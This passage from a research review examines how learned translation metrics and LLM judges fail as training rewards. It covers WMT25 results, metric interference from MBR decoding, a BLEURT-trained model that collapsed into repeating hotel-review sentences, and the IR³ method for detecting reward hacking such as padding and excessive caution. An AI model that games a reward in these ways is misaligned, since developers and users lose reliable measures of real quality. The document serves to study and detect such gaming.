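The last column matters more for training, because methods such as GRPO compare several outputs for one input. GPT-4.1 was the best at ranking systems but much weaker on this measure. The top scorers were YiSi-1 and BERTScore, which compare word vectors, and chrF, which counts shared runs of characters. None of the three was trained on human ratings. But an LLM judge can do well on both tasks. TASER-Ref, which uses OpenAI's o3 reasoning model, scored 0.846 and 0.549.

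Sentinel-cand scores a translation without using the source or a reference, so it can't check whether the meaning is right. Its purpose is to show how well a metric can score by relying on spurious correlations. It scored higher than CometKiwi on both tasks, which is a warning for anyone using quality estimation as a reward, because a generator trained on Sentinel-cand could earn a high reward without translating the source at all.

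Trained metrics did worse here than in recent years, and Lavie and colleagues call for further analysis. They chose difficult source texts, used longer segments and included more languages. Changing the formula for agreement between system rankings made little difference. Some of the translation systems had probably also been tuned on learned metrics, which makes those metrics less reliable for evaluating those systems.

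Agreement also varied widely between languages. Lavie and colleagues tested whether metrics could detect catastrophic translations, which a human rater had scored below 10 out of 100. For each metric, they chose the threshold that gave the best F1 score, which combines the share of bad translations that were flagged with the share of flagged translations that were bad. The table shows these F1 scores, in percent, for translation from English.

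| Rater | Egyptian Arabic | Bhojpuri | Serbian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second human rater | 98 | 78 | 86 |
| Claude 4 | 77 | 61 | 73 |
| GPT-4.1 | 84 | 39 | 74 |
| CometKiwi | 84 | 58 | 55 |
| MetricX-25 | 77 | 37 | 49 |
| COMET | 79 | 30 | 42 |
| chrF | 80 | 36 | 17 |
| Sentinel-src | 76 | 18 | 8 |

Sentinel-src uses only the source text, not the translation, so its scores show what a metric can achieve without being able to recognise a bad translation. For Arabic it scores 76%, and most metrics barely exceed that. Many of the failures involved the wrong language, dialect or script, such as Serbian in Latin letters instead of Cyrillic, which is much the same weakness that WALAR's language check corrected. The second human rater was not better everywhere, scoring 46% for Icelandic against GPT-4.1's 54%.

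### Unfamiliar subjects, long texts and excellent translations

Trained metrics tend to do worse on subjects missing from their training data, according to Lavie and colleagues. The metrics may also learn that translations into a certain language are usually poor and score new ones accordingly. In the Galen study, a more specialised example, COMET barely lowered its scores for catastrophic passages. The WMT25 texts came from news, short stories, social media and speech, so close agreement with human ratings on them is weak evidence that a metric will work for medical or legal translation.

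Long texts are hard to score because most older human ratings cover single sentences. One entry, SEGALE, splits a long text into sentences, aligns them with the source, gives omitted or added sentences the worst score of 25, and averages the sentence scores. This should make a missing paragraph hard to overlook, but it did not clearly improve agreement with people. For the language pairs with references, SEGALE scored 0.654 for ranking systems, compared with 0.681 for the version of MetricX-25 that uses only the source. For the two pairs without references, SEGALE scored higher, at 0.632 compared with 0.594. Averaging sentence scores also misses problems that appear only across sentences, such as a character whose name changes halfway through a story.

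A reference translation can be worse than the translations it is used to score. Human raters placed the professional reference between 9th and 11th of 19 entries for English-Russian and between 11th and 13th of 19 for English-Chinese. A metric that rewards similarity to such a reference may penalise a better translation. YiSi-1's agreement with human rankings of systems was 0.16 lower on language pairs with weak references than on pairs with strong ones, while COMET's was only 0.04 lower. YiSi-1's lead in the overall results therefore doesn't make it the best reward for a model whose translations are already better than the reference.

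Small improvements are also hard to interpret. Lavie and colleagues calculated how large a metric difference between two systems must be before there is an 80% chance that human ratings also differ significantly in the same direction. For COMET the threshold was 0.017, on a scale where the best score is about 1, but a difference of 0.0041 was usually enough for statistical significance in the COMET scores themselves. A statistically significant rise in COMET can therefore be several times smaller than the rise needed to expect a significant improvement in human ratings. For BLEU the threshold was 3.0 points, which is larger than the drop of about two points in the Chinese-English experiment by Pang and colleagues.

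### Tests that resemble training

A better test would be to look for the worst errors among the outputs a metric scores highest. Developers need about 3,000 outputs to have a 95% chance of including a flaw that occurs once in 1,000, but people wouldn't have to read them all. If the flaw always gets the top score, developers could sample 3,000 translations of a sentence and show raters only the ten with the highest scores. A random sample of ten would contain the flaw about 1% of the time.

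Benchmarks already include parts of such a test. Frick and colleagues sampled 32 answers per question and tracked how often a reward model's top choice was correct as it chose among more of them. On programming questions, many reward models made worse choices when given more answers, which a single accuracy figure would not show. Wen, Lou and colleagues found that, with a fixed budget, adding answers to each prompt was more useful than adding prompts.

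*Evaluating Robustness of Reward Models for Mathematical Reasoning* recommends making the right and wrong solutions in a benchmark as similar as possible apart from correctness, so that a reward model can't succeed by recognising a style. Its mathematics benchmark, RewardMATH, compares one correct solution with several wrong ones. RewardMATH scores correlated strongly with the results of optimisation, while RewardBench scores correlated weakly.

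Calibration needs a separate test, because a reward model can rank every pair correctly and still exaggerate small differences. RewardBench 2 includes questions with several equally good answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. Suppose a reward model gives "red" 5.0, "green" 3.0 and the wrong answer "brown" 2.5. It ranks both correct answers above the wrong one, but the gap between the correct answers is four times the gap between "green" and "brown". Training on these scores would mostly teach the generator to say "red". The benchmark also checks whether the gap between right and wrong answers is larger than the gap among the right ones. A translation test could make the same check using several equally good translations of a sentence.

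None of these tests covers text that the starting model almost never writes but that training makes common. To test a metric on such text, developers have to train a generator against it and ask people to rate outputs from versions saved during training, as they would to compare KL penalties. The ratings would show how the metric's accuracy changes during training. Using a small generator would take less compute, but Razin and colleagues found that the best reward model differed between generators, so developers would need to repeat at least part of the test with the generator they intend to train.

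## Can quality still be measured after a metric has shaped the system?

A score can rise without any gain in quality, so developers need another measure to tell whether a remedy worked. Many of the claimed gains were measured with metrics or LLM judges related to the reward, although human raters also support some of them, such as WALAR's.

### When a metric shapes what it evaluates

Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues distinguish two kinds of metric interference in *Adding Chocolate to MINT* (2025). Interference is direct when developers use the metric to choose among finished outputs, as in best-of-N, and indirect when they use it to select training data or as a reward, which affects the generator's parameters. Pombal and colleagues expect direct interference to distort evaluation more.

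They first tested a mild, indirect case, in which metrics are used to filter training data. They trained Gemma-2B, a small language model, on 80,000 translation examples from a pool of 10 million, chosen either at random or by the highest scores on one of three quality estimation metrics. The table shows the English-Chinese results. Lower MetricX scores are better.

| Examples chosen by | CometKiwi | xCOMET | MetricX | chrF |
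|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 67.79 | 69.47 | 3.93 | 24.36 |
| CometKiwi | 72.99 | 73.23 | 2.59 | 26.57 |
| xCOMET | 68.54 | 74.75 | 3.30 | 26.13 |
| MetricX | 72.08 | 73.81 | 2.44 | 24.04 |

Each filtered model scored best on the metric used to select its data. All three also beat random selection on most measures, so filtering probably improved the translations. But it is hard to tell which filter was best, because the ranking depends on the evaluation metric.

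Reward training is also indirect interference, and it can do far more damage. Yan, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *BLEURT Has Universal Translations*, trained small translation models on several metrics, using a method that shifts probability towards each sentence's higher-scoring candidates. When they trained an English-German model on BLEURT, its BLEURT score rose by 15%, but its BLEU score fell to zero and its COMET score became negative. Two nearly identical German sentences praising a hotel's location and staff accounted for 1,075 of the 3,003 test translations. One of them scored 0.87 on BLEURT even when the reference was "123".

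The translation data contained many hotel reviews, which probably made such sentences easy for the model to produce. Training on BLEURT did not cause this collapse for translation into English, so a metric that works well in one language direction can fail completely in another.

### Choosing among candidate translations

Minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding is a common form of direct interference. The generator samples a pool $C$ of candidate translations for a source $x$. A metric $M$ then scores each candidate $y$, using the other candidates as if they were references, and the method returns the candidate with the highest average score:

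$$\hat y=\arg\max_{y\in C}\;\frac{1}{|C|-1}\sum_{y'\in C,\;y'\neq y}M(x,y,y')$$

Suppose the metric compares three candidates in pairs and gives 0.9 for the first and second, 0.7 for the second and third, and 0.5 for the first and third. The candidates' average scores are 0.7, 0.8 and 0.6, so the method returns the second. A translation that resembles many others is less likely to contain an unusual mistake.

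Pombal and colleagues generated 20 candidates per source with Tower-v2-7B, a translation model, and used MBR decoding to choose among them. They compared this with greedy decoding, which takes the most probable token at each step. The table shows the English-Chinese results.

| Translation chosen by | chrF | COMET | BLEURT | CometKiwi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 43.23 | 87.22 | 72.89 | 81.23 |
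| MBR with chrF | 43.45 | 87.15 | 72.78 | 81.16 |
| MBR with COMET | 39.75 | 88.38 | 72.55 | 81.95 |
| MBR with BLEURT | 38.91 | 87.06 | 74.33 | 81.65 |

Choosing translations by COMET raised COMET by 1.16 points and lowered chrF by 3.48. Pombal and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that people would normally prefer the new system more than 90% of the time after a COMET gain of this size, but they consider that an overestimate here. The drop in chrF doesn't prove that quality fell, since chrF also penalises accurate but free wording. Earlier studies found that people rate MBR translations above greedy ones, so part of the gain may be real.

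COMET and BLEURT disagreed in this experiment: choosing translations by either one slightly lowered their scores on the other. In the other three language directions, all the neural metrics agreed. That agreement could mean that the metrics share the same errors, though it would look reassuring to a developer.

To find where the distortion came from, Pombal and colleagues compared scores for individual segments. They started with greedy translations by the 7-billion-parameter model and by a version ten times as large, so that no metric had chosen either set. For more than 70% of segments, COMET and chrF agreed on whether the translation had improved. When MBR with COMET chose the new translations, the two metrics agreed for about 63% of segments, and for roughly a third the new translation scored higher on COMET but not on chrF. Where chrF was unchanged, COMET still rose by almost two points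 on average. Human scores from WMT24 showed a similar distortion.

Evaluating with a different metric, the usual precaution, only partly avoids inflated scores. When BLEURT chose the translations, COMET scores were also inflated, although less so. The two metrics' segment scores correlate at 0.75. Yan and colleagues also found that metrics built on the same pretrained model tended to rise and fall together during training. A second metric is therefore more useful if it differs from the first in design and training data.

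### Using an LLM judge as a second opinion

Choosing outputs with an LLM judge causes the same problem as choosing them with COMET, although the two work differently. In a Chinese-English test, Pombal and colleagues used MBR decoding with Prometheus 2, an open model trained to evaluate text. The Prometheus 2 score rose from 3.54 to 4.06, while COMET fell from 81.58 to 80.78 and chrF from 49.80 to 46.99. InstructScore, another model-based judge, rose slightly, from −6.07 to −5.99, so a developer who checked the result only with this second judge would have seen a small improvement.

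LLM judges also tend to favour outputs from their own model family, including in translation, according to 2024 studies cited by Pombal and colleagues. A model trained on such a judge's scores could raise them by imitating the judge's style, and other judges from that family would probably give it higher scores too.

The experiment by Zhao and colleagues showed that almost empty answers can also score well. A bias towards length is harder to recognise as an error, because people often like longer answers too. A judge that favours length can agree well with people on ordinary answers and still score padding as an improvement after the system has been trained.

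### Correcting the inflated score

Pombal and colleagues propose MintAdjust, which estimates what the interfering metric's score would have been without interference. It needs no human ratings and has three steps:

1. Developers take translations from one or more systems that no metric has shaped, and score them with the interfering metric and several others.
2. They fit a regression model that predicts the interfering metric's score from the other scores. The main experiment used a random forest, which averages the predictions of many small decision trees.
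3. They score the affected system's translations with the other metrics and use the regression model's prediction in place of the interfering metric's score.

Suppose translations by the unaffected systems with a chrF of 40 and a CometKiwi score of 82 usually get 86 from COMET. If a translation chosen by COMET has the same two scores but gets 89 from COMET, MintAdjust replaces the 89 with about 86.

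The test used Tower-v2, which ran MBR decoding with COMET at WMT24. It came first in the automatic ranking for all 11 language pairs, but not in the human ranking. Pombal and colleagues used soft pairwise accuracy to measure how well each metric ranked Tower-v2 against other systems. For each pair of systems, this measure compares the p-value for the human preference with the p-value for the metric's preference. If they are 0.02 and 0.10, the pair scores $1-|0.02-0.10|=0.92$. The table shows the average scores.

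| Metric | All systems | Best systems only |
|---|---|---|
| COMET | 0.8277 | 0.6775 |
| xCOMET | 0.8199 | 0.6476 |
| MetricX | 0.8219 | 0.6522 |
| Average of the metrics other than COMET | 0.8199 | 0.6476 |
| MintAdjust | 0.8278 | 0.6846 |

Replacing COMET with another metric did not help, even though Tower-v2's translations had been chosen with COMET. MintAdjust's lead over plain COMET was 0.0001 for all systems and 0.0071 for the best ones, so the correction is a small improvement at most. A version that used only reference-based metrics and learned from all the other systems' translations did much better, reaching 0.8656 for all systems, but Pombal and colleagues identified it using the same human judgments they used to measure its success.

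MintAdjust relies on the other metrics being less distorted than the interfering one and on their errors partly canceling out. If they all overrate fluent additions, for example, the predicted score will also be too high. The correction can also remove a real improvement that only the interfering metric detects. Developers need to know which metric interfered, and they may be unable to find out for a commercial system.

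The experiment also covered only MBR decoding. Pombal and colleagues point out that there isn't enough human evaluation data to study other kinds of interference, such as preference optimisation. It is therefore unknown whether the method would work on a generator trained with a learned reward, whose outputs can differ much more from those used to fit the regression.

### Human evaluation at WMT25

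Human evaluation is still the standard for checking all these methods. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) evaluated 60 translation systems, 36 from participating teams and 24 added by the organisers. Raters used ESA for 14 language pairs and MQM for the other two.

The ESA raters were mostly translators, linguists or experienced bilingual annotators. Each language pair took between 6,518 and 8,691 annotations, which averaged 23 to 101 seconds each, for a total of about 48 hours of work for English-Ukrainian and 217 for English-Italian. That much work is practical for comparing finished systems once a year, but not for checking every saved version of a generator during training.

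The WMT25 organisers could not have people rate every system, so they used automatic metrics to select about 18 per language pair. In *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems*, Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2025) describe this automatic ranking, which combines three trained metrics (CometKiwi, xCOMET and MetricX) with two LLM judges (GPT-4.1 and Command A). They warn that participants had optimised some systems on these metrics, and that some participants had used the same judging prompt as a reward.

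Shy-hunyuan-MT, a model with 7 billion parameters, came first in the automatic ranking for every language pair except English-Bhojpuri. Human raters placed Gemini 2.5 Pro in the top group for 14 of 16 pairs. They ranked Shy-hunyuan-MT level with the leaders in Italian, second in Czech, and between 8th and 12th in Japanese. The model was trained with GRPO, and its rewards came from a larger version of xCOMET and from an LLM judge that used the organisers' prompt with a different model, DeepSeek V3. These rewards were closely related, but not identical, to the metrics in the ranking.

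The largest disagreement was for Egyptian Arabic. In the table below, MetricX scores are better the closer they are to zero.

| System | CometKiwi | xCOMET | MetricX | GPT-4.1 as judge | Command A as judge | Human raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shy-hunyuan-MT | 0.658 | 0.388 | −5.7 | 75.0 | 76.3 | 3.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.534 | 0.265 | −7.8 | 84.1 | 78.4 | 77.0 |
| Command A | 0.533 | 0.238 | −8.5 | 80.0 | 75.8 | 74.0 |
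| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.552 | 0.267 | −7.6 | 84.5 | 79.5 | 60.6 |

All three trained metrics scored Shy-hunyuan-MT well above the systems that people rated highest. GPT-4.1 ranked it last of these four but still gave it 75 out of 100. These scores show no clear sign that judges favour their own model. GPT-4.1 scored Gemini slightly above itself, although people rated GPT-4.1 much higher, and Command A scored both rivals above itself.

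Reward gaming does not explain the whole gap. Systems often wrote Modern Standard Arabic instead of the Egyptian dialect, an error that the trained metrics were likely to miss. Human raters also gave scores below 4 to CommandR7B and AyaExpanse-8B, two general language models that the organisers themselves had prompted. Kocmi and colleagues suggest only that training on related metrics may explain Shy-hunyuan-MT's high automatic rank, and note that other systems that used metrics in training or selection dropped similarly. Shy-hunyuan-MT was still the best system in the small open model category for 10 language pairs, so its metric-based training had not ruined it.

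Human scores can be unreliable too. On segments that every rater of a language pair scored, the correlation between raters was 0.96 for Egyptian Arabic but only 0.28 for Japanese, 0.23 for Chinese and 0.17 for Maasai. Part of the reason may be that the Arabic outputs ranged from very good to useless, while the best Chinese systems were close in quality. If so, raters agree least when systems are similar, which is when developers most need to detect small differences.

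A later check of the English-Serbian ratings found more serious errors. Some official annotators had left non-existent words unmarked or marked correct passages as wrong. They had also penalised translations in the Latin script inconsistently, with scores from 10 to 90. A researcher with translation experience re-rated nine translations of 40 documents. Claude's score fell from 85.9 to 63.2, while Gemini's fell only from 89.3 to 87.4. One person's ratings aren't enough to establish which scores were right, but Claude's drop is far larger than most of the gains that researchers claim for remedies.

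For this year's task, WMT (2026) proposes human evaluation of all submitted systems except obviously bad outliers, so automatic metrics would no longer decide which ones people see. In *WMT26 General MT shared task*, Kocmi (2026) also announced a new contrastive protocol, and *Contrastive ESA* (2026) is about rating several translations at once. Direct comparison may make small differences easier to judge, though people can still miss an error that all the translations share.

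WMT (2026) also plans a change that might introduce a new form of interference. Its separate task on evaluating metrics would use references made from machine translations that people have edited or that an automatic process has selected and reviewed. If a learned metric selects the translations, a system trained on that metric may resemble the references because the metric shaped both, rather than because the system translates well. Even scores from chrF, which has no learned parameters, could then reflect the metric's bias.

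### Detecting unfamiliar gaming in long texts

Gaming is harder to find in long texts, partly because evaluators often see only pieces of them. At WMT25, the automatic metrics scored paragraphs without the rest of the document, and MQM raters saw excerpts of at most 12 source sentences. A translator that used the same stock phrase once in every chapter, or slowly changed a character's way of speaking, could do well in both evaluations. Kocmi and colleagues also suspect that error marking can give high scores to literary translations that have no technical faults but lose the author's voice.

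Simple counts can reveal some of these problems without a quality metric. Yan and colleagues measured the entropy of the model's outputs, which falls when the same sentence appears many times. For 3,003 test sentences, the maximum is $\log_2 3003\approx 11.55$ bits, which the reference translations reached. The model trained on BLEURT had an entropy of 6.58 bits, the same as if it had used about 96 sentences equally often. In a long document, developers could count repeated phrases and compare the result with the starting model's output. But such counts miss gaming that uses varied wording.

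Disagreement between metrics is another warning sign. In the BLEURT experiment, scores on every other metric fell sharply. At WMT25, however, metrics disagreed too often for disagreement alone to be a useful warning. For each paragraph, Kocmi and colleagues sorted the systems into ten equal groups by each metric's score. For 24% of the translated paragraphs, two metrics placed the same translation at least six groups apart. Copied source text and output in the wrong language accounted for little of this disagreement.

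Developers could instead compare how much the metrics disagree before and after training, because a sudden rise would be more informative than a high level. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that the approach fails if all the metrics have the same defect.

Manual inspection can find problems that nobody has thought to measure. The Serbian check, for instance, showed that GemTrans, a middle-ranked system, had more errors than the human translation but also more passages that were exceptionally natural, which ordinary error marking does not credit. But inspection is slow, and Wen and colleagues show that raters can become worse at recognising a model's wrong outputs after the model has undergone reward training. Developers therefore need a way to choose which texts people should read.

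In *IR³*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) try to infer what a generator has learned to maximise. Their method needs only the model's answers from before and after reward training, not the original reward model. The optimum under a KL penalty depends on the reward in a known way, so the change in the model's probabilities contains information about that reward.

For each prompt, the method takes one answer $y^+$ from the trained model and four answers $y_j^-$ from the starting model. A new reward model $R$ then learns to pick out the trained model's answer by minimising

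$$-\log\frac{e^{R(x,y^+)}}{e^{R(x,y^+)}+\sum_{j=1}^{4}e^{R(x,y_j^-)}}$$

If training has made answers longer and more cautious, $R$ will tend to score long, cautious answers higher. A second network, a sparse autoencoder, splits each score into contributions from many features. To label a feature, Beigi and colleagues had GPT-4o summarise the common traits of the texts that activated it most.

The method then needs a set of answers that people already know to be gamed. It compares each feature's average contribution on these answers, $\bar H_i$, with its mean $\mu_i$ and standard deviation $\sigma_i$ on ordinary ones:

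$$H_i=\frac{\bar H_i-\mu_i}{\sigma_i}$$

A feature counts as suspicious if it raises the reward on gamed answers and $H_i$ is above 2. Suppose a feature for unnecessary caveats usually adds 0.1 to the score, with a standard deviation of 0.2, but adds 0.7 on gamed answers. Then $H_i=(0.7-0.1)/0.2=3$, and the method flags it. The flagged features' total contribution to a new answer's score measures how strongly that answer shows signs of gaming.

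Beigi and colleagues first tested the reconstruction on models trained with five known reward models. The rank correlation between the reconstructed and original rewards ranged from 0.81 to 0.89, although the paper's introduction gives at least 0.89 for all five. They then tested detection in three settings. The table shows the probability that a gamed answer gets a higher suspicion score than an ordinary one, where 0.5 is chance.

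| Kind of gaming | Original reward | Simple rule for that kind | IR³ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over-optimisation of a simulated reward | 0.72 | 0.58 | 0.91 |
| Excessive length | 0.68 | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| Excessive caution | 0.71 | 0.63 | 0.86 |

For length, the method found 22 suspicious features, covering elaboration, repetition, unnecessary caveats and padding with lists. These features are more useful than a word count because they can help developers distinguish long, substantive answers from padded ones.

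These results are good enough to help choose which texts to inspect, but not to replace inspection. Suppose a detector catches 75% of gamed answers and wrongly flags 15% of good ones. If 1% of answers are gamed, it will flag about 20 good answers for every gamed one it catches. Reviewers who read only the flagged answers would still find gamed ones about five times as often as in a random sample.

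The greater difficulty is that IR³ needs roughly 100 to 500 labeled examples of gaming to identify the suspicious features. Beigi and colleagues acknowledge that this limits its use for unanticipated gaming, the kind developers most need help with. Several different rewards can also explain the same change in behavior, so the reconstruction may attribute the change to a feature that training never rewarded. The experiments used assistants' answers rather than long translations or stories.

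Without labeled examples, developers could still have people read the outputs that score highest under the reconstructed reward, along with the starting model's outputs for the same prompts. That might expose a habit nobody had thought to look for. It would work only if readers recognised the habit as a fault, and they might miss a pattern spread over a whole book when reading only passages from it.
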